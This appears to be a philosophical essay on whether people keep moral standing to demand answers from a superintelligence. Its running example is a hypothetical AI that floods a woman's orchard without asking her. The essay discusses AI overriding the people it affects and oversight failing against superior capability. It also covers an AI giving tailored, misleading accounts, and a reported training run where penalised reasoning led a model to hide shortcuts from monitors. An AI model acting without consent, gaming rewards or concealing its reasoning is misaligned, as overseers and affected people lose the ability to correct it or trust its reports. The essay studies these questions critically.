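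On this theory, the gap in power matters because it reduces what a superintelligence has reason to offer people. Suppose the valley is worth V to the superintelligence. If it seizes the valley, it loses c to whatever resistance people put up and ends up with V − c. If it buys the valley at a price p, it ends up with V − p. A purely self-interested agent does better by buying only if p is less than c. As people become less able to resist, c falls toward zero, and so does the most the agent has reason to offer them.

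Gauthier forbids the parties to bargain from what they have gained by coercion. But his reason for accepting that rule is the prospect of cooperation, so the rule gives little protection to people whose cooperation nobody needs.

One hope for Mara is that her abilities might complement the agent's. A country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything, because it can then concentrate on what it does best. This explains why trading is better than working alone, but not why it would be better than taking the other party's land.

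The other hope is that the agent is benevolent and might pay far more than c because it cares what happens to Mara. But Gauthier derives moral constraints from what people would accept if they took no interest in each other's interests, so a generous payment would be evidence that the agent cares about Mara, not that she has a right to the payment.

Darwall would say that Gauthier has shown only when it benefits us to treat someone as having a claim, not when they have one. Gauthier could answer that there is no further fact to show. I doubt that arguments about superintelligence alone would persuade either side, but ordinary cases count heavily against Gauthier. He accepted that his theory puts animals and people born with severe disabilities outside the morality of mutual advantage. Most people are more confident that we can wrong a severely disabled person than they are in any theory about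 bargaining.

### Competence in a world of cleverer people

Wikler's argument, from a 2009 chapter on paternalism and cognitive enhancement, starts from how we already treat some adults. *Future Incompetence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the chapter at length. Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves or others while they live on certain kinds of farm. They become "incompetent" when they move to the city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities.

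1. Society may restrict the freedom of adults who cannot manage their affairs safely, in order to protect them.
2. Whether someone can manage depends partly on how complicated their surroundings are.
3. The majority may arrange those surroundings to suit itself, and the less able have no natural right to stop it.
4. If most people enhanced their intelligence and rebuilt society to match, ordinary adults could no longer manage safely.
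5. The enhanced majority could then restrict the freedom of ordinary adults, for the same reason that ordinary adults now restrict the freedom of others.

Wikler asks whether the enhanced would be within their rights to do this, presumably with humanitarian intent, and answers, "In a word: yes." He wonders whether we object because we have good reason to distrust self-appointed guardians or only because we would be the ones under their control.

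In *Human Enhancement*, a review of the collection that includes Wikler's chapter, Streiffer (2010) calls the chapter depressing. He reports that Wikler also suggests ordinary people might act unfairly if they insisted on running their own lives, because this would burden more intelligent people, who would have to keep tax forms simple, for example.

The third premise is the most doubtful. If a majority builds a city to suit itself and other people get lost in it, we often think the majority should put up better signs, and we don't generally think it may lock those people up. How much it owes the less able depends on how burdensome it would be to accommodate them. A superintelligence differs from Wikler's enhanced majority in this respect, because it could cope with almost any surroundings and so would have less need to rebuild them for its own convenience. It might still find that simple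 institutions waste a great deal of water.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, a reply to Wikler, argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict those of normal ability. This argument holds only if ordinary adults remain competent after the world around them has changed, and Wikler argues that they might not.

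Political philosophers have a similar debate about rule by the wise. *Epistocratic Paternalism* concedes that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone. But it holds that taking over is plausibly justified, as it is with children, if the person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. A superintelligence would presumably do enough better in most matters, so the justification would depend on what counts as "low enough". Estlund likewise holds that a person's competence sets limits on their right against paternalism, even when that right rests on a claim to rule oneself and not on good results.

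### Why more ability might add no authority

John Rawls gave the best-known account of how people can be equal despite having unequal abilities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observed that some points inside a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. He called being inside the circle a range property. He thought that having the capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good is also a range property, and that it entitles a person to equal justice even though some people have more of the underlying abilities.

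Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that we can have moral reasons to consider only the range property, which is whether someone is inside the circle, without denying that some people are further in than others. An official at a polling station, for example, checks that a voter is old enough without asking how wise she is. Carter thinks that people construct moral and political status socially, and that they ought to construct it in this way. Mara could use this argument with the superintelligence, which will know exactly how far in she is but would have to disregard that information.

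Allen Buchanan applied the same idea to enhanced human beings in a 2009 paper. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong*, quotes him as saying that once someone reaches the threshold, how well they reason or hold others accountable "does not affect one's moral status". Someone with greater powers of this kind would be "an enhanced person", not a new kind of being that ranks above persons. David DeGrazia, in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, reports that for Buchanan the only property that matters is being accountable for reasons. DeGrazia suspects there is no sharp boundary between the least mature persons and the cleverest animals.

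None of this answers Wikler's argument as it stands. According to Streiffer, Wikler thought that our right to run our own lives would be insecure whether competence is measured relative to other people or against a threshold. If the threshold is the ability to manage one's affairs, it rises whenever those affairs get more complicated.

The threshold for second-personal competence does not rise in the same way. "Don't divert the water at night" is no harder to understand when a superintelligence says it. If the superintelligence's rules became so intricate that a person could not see their point even after a patient explanation, it could no longer sensibly blame her for breaking them. It would have to simplify the rules or stop holding her to them, but she would be as capable as before of being held to a rule she understood. Wikler may be right about managing a life, but it doesn't follow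 that he is right about standing.

Agar raises a more basic doubt, using a distinction he takes from Thomas Douglas. Above a strong threshold, no improvement makes a difference, while above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Language schools use weak thresholds. Students whose Spanish differs a little are all in the intermediate class, and those who improve enough move up to the advanced one. All the humans we have ever met could be in the intermediate class for persons, and their equality with one another would not show that there is no higher class.

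Buchanan complained that nobody can describe what a higher threshold would be like. Agar replies that we should expect this, because if the higher status depends on a kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it and would already have the status. He suggests that we defer to sincere beings much cleverer than we are, just as he believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

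Darwall's followers can't simply dismiss a superintelligence's claim to rank above humans, since he agrees that reliable people have authority over what we believe. If a superintelligence with an excellent record told Mara that it ranked above her, she would have some reason to believe it. But she could believe it only on trust, so the superintelligence still could not blame her for failing to act on it. Nor would the existence of a higher class take away the standing she already had, just as the existence of an advanced Spanish class doesn't stop intermediate students from ordering lunch in Spanish and complaining if it doesn't come.

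### How a superintelligence might still outrank us

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, finds it plausible that there is a level of "good enough" above which everyone has full and equal status. (He uses "moral standing" to mean what this report calls moral status.) He still sees three ways a being might matter more than a human.

A superintelligence might have far more of something that already counts, such as happiness, rationality or the capacity to flourish. We do not give extra weight to people who feel joy and misery more intensely than others, so a modest surplus would not give it higher status. The difference would have to be large enough to be a difference in kind. Alternatively, it might have the same formal status as a human but so much more at stake that its interests usually come first, just as a utilitarian might save a human before a mouse while counting their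 equal pleasures equally.

A superintelligence might have a capacity relevant to moral status that we cannot conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain but cannot follow an ethical norm, and it has no idea that it is missing anything. Schwitzgebel asks whether we might be missing something too. People who think moral status rests on only one thing, such as practical reason, can say no, but those who think it rests on several things have no obvious reason to suppose humans have them all.

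The remaining possibility is that an artificial person might split into a hundred copies and later merge some of them. If each person counts for one, it is unclear whether this being counts for one, a hundred, or something in between, and Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer.

Any of these could count against Mara when her interests conflict with the superintelligence's. If the valley had to flood to save either her orchard or a hundred copies of the superintelligence, she might rightly lose. Agar describes a similar idea from Jeff McMahan, who thinks that sacrificing a person is very hard to justify but not always wrong, and that sacrificing some other beings could be even harder to justify. These cases concern how much Mara's demand weighs against other considerations, so she could lose every such conflict and still have the authority to ask why. Similarly, a court that can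 pay only one of two creditors might have reason to prefer the poor one, whose need is greater, but the rich one is still a creditor.

### Living at its sufferance

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks that people who work on making AI friendly have missed the problem with this, which is that humans would still be pets even if their owner were kind.

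He relies on Pettit's account of freedom. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a building in which every door is open. To be free there, you also need "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity. A slave with an easygoing master may never find a door closed, but he will plan his day around what the master would allow.

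Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would be a benevolent dictator, and that its power would still be arbitrary even if it interfered only when this was in our interests. He holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that a government must listen to its citizens and justify itself in terms they accept. If it fails to convince them, they must also be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence might listen very well, but the people who worry about it generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, which is why they want it to be friendly.

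Suppose the makers of a superintelligence could guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks we would still be at its mercy, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were incapable of ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with that limit would be a real agent. If he is right about the second point, then the safer humans make the machine, the less sense it may make to hold it answerable for anything.

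Hume and Sparrow start from much the same fact, that the weaker party has everything only by the stronger party's permission. Hume concludes that this is not unjust. Sparrow objects on the weaker party's behalf, and his objection makes sense only if the weaker party is owed something better. Slaves had a claim to freedom even though they lacked the means to take it, since otherwise it would not have been wrong to keep them enslaved.

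Mara could therefore accept everything Sparrow says and still have her standing, but she would have no way to enforce it. If she thinks the agent should have flooded the next valley, she can tell it so, and if she is right it may well change its plans. But if it hears her out and opens the sluices anyway, she can do nothing more. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts this situation with central banking. Central banks also know more than the people they serve, but their independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do. A formal power to override a superintelligence would not be enough if nobody could use it in practice. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, but here the source is the gap in capability, which institutional reform cannot remove. The paper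 concludes that Pettit's idea of control through contestation needs new theoretical work before anyone can apply it to this case.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2025) replies to Sparrow that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Many religious believers think they live under a God whose power nobody could check, and they do not regard this as a misfortune. Sparrow himself allows that there could be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, so the disagreement is partly about how much freedom is worth. But a person who is content under a power she cannot check still has no means of holding it to account. If Luck is right, Mara's position would be easier to bear, but her complaints would be no more effective.

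Pettit's standard is also open to an objection. If the bare capacity to interfere amounts to domination, nobody has ever been free, because a large enough group of neighbours could do whatever they liked to any of us. This has some force against an all-or-nothing reading, but Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. Neighbours have to find one another and agree on a plan, and the police may stop them, whereas a single agent that runs the water supply faces fewer obstacles.

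A more promising answer is that others could do the checking on humans' behalf. Most people could not restrain a large company on their own, so they rely on courts and regulators that can. If other superintelligences could stop the water manager whenever Mara had a good complaint, her standing would have some effect again. But Sparrow could fairly ask who would check those superintelligences, and it would not be enough to answer that they are friendly too.

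### What Mara would lose

If Hume's argument is sound as it is usually read, or if Gauthier's is sound, Mara has no standing against the superintelligence. Wikler's conclusion would take away her authority to run her own affairs, including her authority to refuse the orchard the superintelligence chose for her. She could still complain of mistreatment, as a person under guardianship can complain of a guardian who steals. Sparrow's conclusion would leave her with all her authority but unable to use it.

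The two views would differ in practice if the balance of power ever changed. Suppose that fifty years after the flood, people find a reliable way to shut the agent down. On the usual reading of Hume, they acquire rights against it at about that time, and Mara's grandchildren have no grievance about the valley. If Sparrow is right instead, the grandchildren have had a grievance all along and can now act on it.

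## Whether a superintelligence can be answerable to humans at all

If a storm had burst the dam above Mara's valley, she would still have lost her orchard, but she would have had nobody to complain to. Her grievance against the superintelligence makes sense only if it can answer for what it does. If it can't, she has no authority over it, as Darwall defines authority.

Some people think a machine lacks what it takes to owe anybody an answer. Others have said that God is too far above us to owe us one, and someone might say the same of a superintelligence. Even if the agent did owe Mara its reasons, she might be unable to tell whether they were good.

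### Fitting replies

Suppose Mara writes to the agent that it had no right to flood her orchard without asking. It replies that she is right, that it should have asked, and that it is sorry. The agent's ability to write a suitable apology was never in doubt, so this reply doesn't show that it is answerable to her.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, commits itself to nothing when it replies. The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Other people may ask you to back it up, and if you can't, they stop taking your word for things. People check a model's sentences, quote them and rely on them, but on Fenoglio's view only humans are accountable for what follows. This would still be true of a more capable model, though forgetting it would be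 more dangerous.

No test of a model's behaviour could refute Fenoglio's argument, because it concerns whether the model has a position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and stop relying on it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position. A superintelligence would seem to have it if it managed water under a charter and lost part of its remit whenever it broke its word. But a superintelligence too powerful for any sanction to affect would not have it, however sincerely it replied to challenges.

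Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that no machine can be answerable to humans. They hold that duties exist only between beings who could in principle trade places. A shop owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that the banker could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. In their view, an AI could never trade places with a human because it does not face death or insecurity and does not justify its actions by moral norms as humans do.

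This requires too much similarity between the parties. A man can owe things to a pregnant woman even though he will never be pregnant. The agent and Mara could also swap roles in the sense that matters, since she would owe it something if she wrecked its pumps.

Even if the agent need not be like us, we still have to say what it would take for it to recognise Mara's authority. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that the agent must be committed to a norm, which includes being ready to criticise itself and do better. Obeying the norm is not enough, and is not even necessary, since we hold people accountable precisely when they break one. Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to test for commitment without guessing at a machine's beliefs. The tester changes the system's internal limits, such as how much it can remember, and sees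 whether it changes its methods to keep pursuing the goal as well as it still can. Someone committed to keeping appointments would start writing them down if his memory began to fail, whereas someone who turned up merely out of habit might just start missing them.

But Darwall's scrupulous man would pass the test. He would reproach himself if he stepped on someone's foot, though he would deny that anyone could demand that he not do it. The test can therefore show that an agent is committed to a norm without showing that it thinks it owes Mara anything.

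A test designed for companies comes closer. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, start from the case of David Dao, a doctor who was seriously injured in 2017 when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame Dao, and this made people angrier, as if they had expected the company itself to own up. Morrison and his co-authors set three conditions for holding a company responsible:

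- It must be possible to feel resentment or indignation toward it, and not just toward its staff.
- Expressing those feelings to it must be able to start a dialogue.
- It must be able to acknowledge other people's authority. This means treating the person who complains as a source of reasons, giving her complaint weight because it is hers, and responding with either a justification or an admission and amends.

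They do not claim that any company meets these conditions. On their account, a psychopath can hold a conversation about what he did but is not moved by anyone's authority, so he meets the first two conditions and fails the third. An agent that produced perfect apologies only to calm people would fail for the same reason.

Some philosophers object that blame is pointless unless its target can feel something. David Shoemaker argues that an angry victim wants remorse, by which he means a painful grasp of what the victim went through. Without that feeling, he argues, the victim could never be sure an apology was sincere. Morrison and colleagues reply that we can't be sure with humans either, and that the best anyone can offer is a credible signal of sincerity.

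The agent could send such a signal by complying when it would be easier not to. Suppose Mara told it to stop improving her new orchard. If it stopped, even though it knew that the trees would do worse and that it could have quickly changed her mind, that would be some evidence that it gave weight to her instruction. But it might have complied only to gain her trust.

### Who bears the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks that even if a machine always decided correctly, people would still deserve to have some decisions made by someone who appreciates what those decisions mean for their lives. Examples are a life sentence and an insurer's refusal to cover a lifesaving treatment. The decision-maker must also endorse the decision as their own and tell the affected person about it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. If nobody bears it, the person affected does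 not get what Darwall called recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are persons. An official who passes on a computer's verdict has not borne the weight, even if every expert agrees with the verdict.

Susienka objects partly that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few respects. That objection would hardly apply to a superintelligence that knew Mara well enough to write the apology she wanted. But an AI could know everything about a person without taking responsibility for what it does to her. Susienka doubts that an AI could take responsibility, because it has no self-consciousness or emotion and does not share our vulnerability. For example, the agent that flooded the orchard has never had a home that it could lose.

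Mara may not need the agent to share her vulnerability in order to hold it answerable. A judge who loses sleep over a prisoner's sentence may still refuse to explain it. A judge who sleeps well but gives full reasons, and reopens the case when the prisoner points out a mistake, is more answerable, though we might think better of the first as a person. Mara can reasonably demand reasons and a willingness to reconsider, but it would be strange to demand that the agent agonize over its decisions. Susienka could accept this and still say that Mara deserves more than answerability.

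Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, challenge the assumption that a machine must be able to feel before it can have our kind of moral status. They draw on John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which counts anyone with two "moral powers" as a full and equal member of society for purposes of justice. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is roughly the ability to act on fair terms with others. The second is the capacity for a conception of the good, or roughly the ability to form and pursue an idea of what is worth having in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires experience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle have both. They say a machine with both powers would be "a self-authenticating source of valid claims", a phrase they take from Rawls.

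Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's AI agents have these powers or that future ones will acquire them by accident. Someone would have to build a system to have them in a stable form. The system would also have to persist, because Rawls attributes the powers to people over a complete life. A copy of a model that ran for a few minutes might feel something, but they think it much less clear that it could be a person.

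It also matters to Mara whether the agent persists. If the version that flooded her valley was replaced the following spring, she may have to complain to a successor that knows about the flood only from records. Governments have the same problem and partly solve it by making each administration inherit the last one's debts. A new minister can pay what the old one owed and apologise on the government's behalf, but may not be able to explain the old one's reasons.

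Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect many people to conclude that Rawls's account is flawed if a machine without feelings can satisfy it. They reply that requiring sentience would make citizenship depend on a disputed theory of the mind, which Rawls meant his account to avoid. They also deny that artificial persons should simply get the same rights as human ones, because the two would differ so much in what they need and what keeps them in existence.

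Their argument is about who counts as a person in politics, and it does not prove that such an agent would treat Mara's demand as valid. But an agent with a working sense of justice would presumably accept that people who share fair terms with it are entitled to complain when it breaks those terms. If so, whether a superintelligence is answerable to us may depend on whether its builders decide to make it so.

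### Where complaints would go instead

If the agent cannot answer, Mara has to direct her demands to people. She could complain to the company that built it, the officials who oversee it, or the government that gave it control of the sluices. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) recommends this approach for every AI system, treating the system as the outcome of a political process in which people with competing aims settled what it would do. Dai is sceptical of holding AI systems responsible partly because it is unclear how much control they have over the harms they cause. That doubt would hardly apply to an agent that can open a dam whenever it chooses, but Mara can still ask whoever gave it that power to explain the decision.

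People could still provide redress. A government can compensate Mara for a decision it did not make, much as an insurer pays for a fire it did not start. But the official who visits her may not know why the agent chose her valley and not the next one, and cannot promise that it won't happen again. Someone who approved the agent's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it could tell Mara only that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini say that such a person is acting as the machine's instrument.

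Making a human sign off on each decision doesn't solve this. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. *Dignity as Answerability* similarly describes institutions that prefer to let AI carry out decisions while humans take the blame. Mara can then be angry with the official who signed off, but her anger is misplaced if the official could not have decided otherwise.

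Morrison and colleagues add a practical requirement for companies that also applies to a superintelligence. People who have been wronged need a forum for their complaints, and that forum must be connected to the procedures by which the company makes decisions. A complaints office with no connection to whatever controls the sluices would not make anybody answerable, even if its human staff were sympathetic.

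### Job asks for a hearing

The best-known demand for an answer from a vastly superior being is in the Book of Job. Job is a good man who loses his flocks, his ten children and his health. His friends reason that God cannot be unjust, so Job must deserve his suffering or need correcting, and they tell him to repent. As *A Joban Theology of Consolation* describes it, Job accepts that nobody could successfully charge God with injustice, but still insists that he did nothing to earn his ruin and that it has not made him better. He wants to argue his case with God in person, and complains that no umpire has authority over them both.

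God eventually speaks to Job from a whirlwind and asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. He never tells Job the reason for his suffering. The reader knows from the opening chapters that God let Satan ruin Job to see whether he would stay faithful. Job submits. God then rebukes Job's friends for not having spoken rightly of him, as Job had, and gives Job twice his former wealth and ten more children.

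Like Mara, Job ends up with more property than he lost. God appears in response to his complaint but never tells him why he lost it. Mara received a full explanation before she had made any complaint.

God's speech from the whirlwind seems to say that Job is too small to call God to account, but God also rebukes Job's friends, which makes it hard to read the book simply as a lesson in humility. *Protest and Enlightenment in the Book of Job* reads the book as a sharp challenge to traditional ideas about God, and criticises the Christian philosophers Alvin Plantinga and Eleonore Stump for reading it through their theology. The Christian Century's *Taking God to court* argues that "proper piety" demands complaint against God when the innocent suffer. It quotes a scene in which the grieving Jacob tells Eliezer to side with him rather than with God, because God is "overgreat" and laughs at Eliezer's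 concern.

This counts against the assumption of Job's friends that anyone who complains to a perfectly good being must have misunderstood something. Mara's neighbours might easily make the same assumption about a superintelligence with an excellent record. It doesn't prove that God owes Job an answer, because people might be right to protest to a power that owes them nothing, if only to avoid pretending that what happened was fine.

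### A God who owes nothing

In *Neglected Values, Shrunken Agents, Happy Endings* (2002), the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams argues that God is not a member of our moral community because of a "size gap" between him and everything he created. In her view, nothing we could do would in itself count as an appropriate move toward God, any more than a worm shows respect for people by wiggling to the right instead of the left. Even the most mature human adult is like an infant beside him. Adams borrows from the medieval theologian Anselm the idea that creatures owe it to God to be what he made them for, and that God owes them nothing.

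Adams took suffering seriously. She wrote mainly about evils so terrible that they give a person reason to doubt whether their life could be worth living. She believed that God would eventually make such lives good for the people who lived them, out of goodness rather than obligation. She also held that people are infants compared with God but are still adults in relation to one another, and may hold each other responsible in the ordinary way. Someone who took this view of a superintelligence could say that people have no claims on the machine without changing anything about how people deal with one another.

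A mother owes her baby a great deal, even though the baby cannot call her to account. Other people can do so on its behalf, and the child may do so itself twenty years later. So the comparison with infants does not by itself show that God owes us nothing. Adams also needs her claims about the value of God and creatures. The comparison with worms is weak because a wiggling worm isn't telling us anything, whereas Mara is making a demand that the agent fully understands.

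Mark Murphy reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *God's Own Ethics*. Duncan (2018), in a review of the book, introduces the problem with a magic button that would rid the world of malaria. If you were the only person who could press it and said you didn't wish to concern yourself with malaria, people would think you were ignoring a very strong reason. God could also end malaria and does not. In answer, Murphy distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to act, other things being equal, while a justifying reason makes it rational to act but leaves you free not to. The suffering malaria causes is a requiring reason for humans, but Murphy thinks the welfare of creatures gives God only justifying reasons.

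His argument, as Duncan reports it, runs roughly as follows.

1. God is absolutely perfect, and sovereignty is one of his perfections.
2. A being has greater sovereignty the more it is free to choose.
3. So if there are several reasonable views of what binds God, we should prefer the one that leaves him most freedom.
4. It is reasonable to hold that creatures' welfare does not require God to act. Creatures are good only by sharing in God's goodness, so making them better off adds no value to what already exists.
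5. We should therefore hold that God may promote our welfare but does not have to.

The one limit Murphy sets is that God can never intend evil. Murphy's later reply to a critic, *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, describes the resulting ethics as "much more minimal" than perfect love or perfect moral goodness. God can voluntarily take on further duties, for example by making a promise.

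Duncan finds this limit hard to reconcile with the rest of Murphy's view. If requiring God to respect the good of creatures by never intending them evil does not insult his sovereignty, it is unclear why also requiring him to promote their good would. Murphy's view also implies that God could be indifferent to evil and still be holy. Maitzen, in *Perfection, Evil, and Morality*, goes further, arguing that the only well-motivated belief in God is belief in a perfectly good God. He describes a real case of a child's suffering that such a God, arguably, ought to have prevented.

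### An agent that humans built

Even if Adams and Murphy are right about God, little of their reasoning applies to a superintelligence. Anselm thought creatures were in God's debt because they get their existence from him, but a superintelligence would get its existence from us. This doesn't mean it would owe us whatever we built it for, since children don't owe their parents whatever their parents had them for. But it could not use the argument from creation to put itself above its makers.

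Murphy looks for the view of God that leaves God the most freedom, because he holds that a perfect being must have as much sovereignty as possible. Nobody has a similar reason to interpret a water manager's duties as loosely as possible. The value of Mara's orchard also doesn't come from the water manager, whereas Murphy thinks the value of creatures comes from God.

The God of these arguments also cannot make a mistake. A superintelligence could be wrong about next year's rain, or about how much an orchard mattered to the person who planted it, even if it was wrong far less often than we are. Job's friends could argue from God's perfection that there must have been a good reason for what happened to Job, but Mara's neighbours could justifiably say only that there was probably a good reason for what happened to her.

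Murphy's point about promises does apply to a superintelligence. If it undertook to give reasons to the people it affected, Mara would have a claim to those reasons, whatever she thought about the size gap. Murphy imagines God promising that the lives of those who obey him will go better as a whole. Murphy counts the afterlife in this, so no amount of suffering on earth could show that God had broken his word. A superintelligence's promise would need to be more specific, committing it to make up for the flood while Mara was still alive.

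Job had no umpire to hear his complaint against God because nothing existed before God that could have appointed one. Humans exist before any superintelligence, so they could decide in advance who would hear complaints against it. Sparrow would doubt that this arrangement could hold against so powerful an agent, but that doubt is about enforcement, not about whether the agent owes anyone an answer.

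### Reasons too difficult to follow

Even if the agent is answerable and sincere, and gave Mara a true account of why it flooded the valley, that account might be useless to her. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, by Tony Rost, distinguishes two ways this could happen. Reasoning is opaque if we lack access to it, and incomprehensible if we could not follow it even with full access.

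Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, although the company that made it kept its workings secret. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that people could have understood if the company had disclosed it, just as a patient reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion. Rost expects a superintelligence, however, to be incomprehensible, because its advantage over us would come from thinking in ways we can't, and it would lose that advantage if it kept to reasoning we could follow.

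People could instead judge the agent by its results, as Raz's account of authority would allow, but nobody can observe what the drought would have done if the valley had stayed dry. The agent could also influence the measures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still tracked anything people cared about.

Rost also argues that the usual safeguards would fail together with a superintelligence. If a central bank publishes obscure minutes, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a different one. But all of these safeguards rely on overseers who can judge for themselves how well the institution is doing. If the overseers of a superintelligence cannot do that, they won't understand what it discloses, learn much by questioning it, or know when to penalise it.

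This is a serious problem, but it affects some parts of an explanation more than others. Mara may be unable to check the forecast, but she can assess a statement like "I thought it was worse for twelve villages to run dry than for you to lose your orchard, and I didn't ask you because I expected you to refuse." She might accept the first half and be furious about the second. Many complaints against officials are like this, and people can make them without having more technical knowledge than the official.

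Rost could reply that a superintelligence might weigh things in a way we couldn't follow either. In that case the agent should say so, and it would then be asking Mara to trust it rather than justifying itself to her. Surgeons ask for trust too, but other surgeons can review their work.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which is about ordinary computer systems, argues that people need explanations from institutions to look after their own interests. They need to know roughly which rules apply to them so they can plan, and why a decision went against them so they can spot and contest mistakes. (Whether the law gives them a right to such explanations is a separate question.) An explanation can serve these purposes without reproducing every step of the reasoning. If Mara learns that the agent flooded her valley partly because its records showed the orchard as abandoned,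 she can correct the records without understanding the rest of its reasoning.

Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Artificial Persons*, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who use such systems to exercise power owe the whole political community an explanation. It must enable reasonably competent members to determine that those people are using their power legitimately and have the authority to do so. This helps Mara if she cannot follow the explanation but some of her fellow citizens can. If nobody can, then by Lazar's standard the agent's power over the valley is not legitimate, even if the agent did the right thing. By Vredenburgh's standard, a partial explanation would still have been worth giving.

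### An account made to satisfy

The agent knew what Mara wanted to hear, so it may have given her a tailored account instead of a justification. A justification gives the reasons the agent acted on and offers them as good enough, whereas a tailored account gives whatever will satisfy the listener. A tailored account can still be true; for example, the agent may have had forty reasons for choosing that valley and told Mara the three she would find easiest to accept.

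Some tailoring is harmless. A good doctor explains an operation differently to a nurse and to a frightened child, but her reason for operating is the same. If the agent told Mara that it had flooded the valley to save the villages, and told a local investor that it had done so to protect land prices, it would have tailored the reasons themselves. Mara might discover this by comparing her letters with other people's. She could also ask whether the agent would still have flooded the valley if the villages had had another source of water. If it would have, saving the villages was not the deciding reason.

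When a human official's explanation satisfies people, we often take that as a sign that it is a good one. An official who faces many different critics, and can't predict what each will accept, usually does best to find sound reasons. A superintelligence could find an account to satisfy each critic whether or not it had acted well, so Mara's satisfaction would be almost no evidence that it had.

A model's account of itself can stop matching its conduct without anyone intending it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people monitoring them some idea of what they are doing. In "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts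 it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was a single training run, on a model far less capable than the agent in Mara's valley, but it shows that pressure on an account can make it look better while making it less informative.

Mara would therefore learn more from notes the agent made while deciding than from a letter it wrote to her afterwards. But an agent that could foresee her complaint could also foresee that she would ask for the notes, and could write them with that in mind.

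## The view that a claim met in advance is still a claim

Lena borrows a hundred dollars from Omar and promises to repay him by Friday. She gives him the money on Tuesday, before he asks for it. She is repaying a debt rather than giving him a gift, because he could have demanded the money if she had kept it past Friday.

Someone who thinks people keep their standing to make a claim even when it is met in advance would say that Mara was still owed her compensation, though the superintelligence gave it to her before she asked. The opposite view oddly implies that people have claims only against those who fail to meet them unprompted.

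Omar had a claim on Monday, even though he could not yet demand payment. A sharper critic might point out that he could not have demanded the money on Tuesday either, since it wasn't due until Friday, and that if Lena always pays early, he is never entitled to insist on payment. But on Monday Omar could have waived the debt, which means releasing Lena from her duty to pay, and he could not have released her from a debt that did not yet exist.

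Nascimento (2025) argues in *On the normative impact of demanding, a hohfeldian interpretation* that a demand from Omar would be out of place if Lena has decided to pay and they both know it. Demanding makes most sense when a debtor has announced that she won't pay, because it gives her a reason to reconsider. The philosopher Carl Wellman thought a demand also makes the duty more stringent, since ignoring an explicit demand shows contempt. Nascimento doubts this, because a debtor who flees might be afraid of her creditor rather than contemptuous. On either account, the demand puts pressure on someone who already owes the money. Mara would not need that pressure if the agent was always going to pay, but she would still have had the claim.

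### Being owed something and being able to demand it

In *Rights and Demands* (2018), Margaret Gilbert holds that a person is owed an act if and only if he has the standing to demand it, according to Gopal Sreenivasan's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If Lena owes Omar money, for example, he has the standing to demand it from her, even if he never does.

Gilbert also distinguishes demands from commands. A command given with authority creates a right to obedience, whereas a person can demand something with authority only if they already have a right to it. If this is correct, Mara loses no right by never making her demand, because making it would not have given her one.

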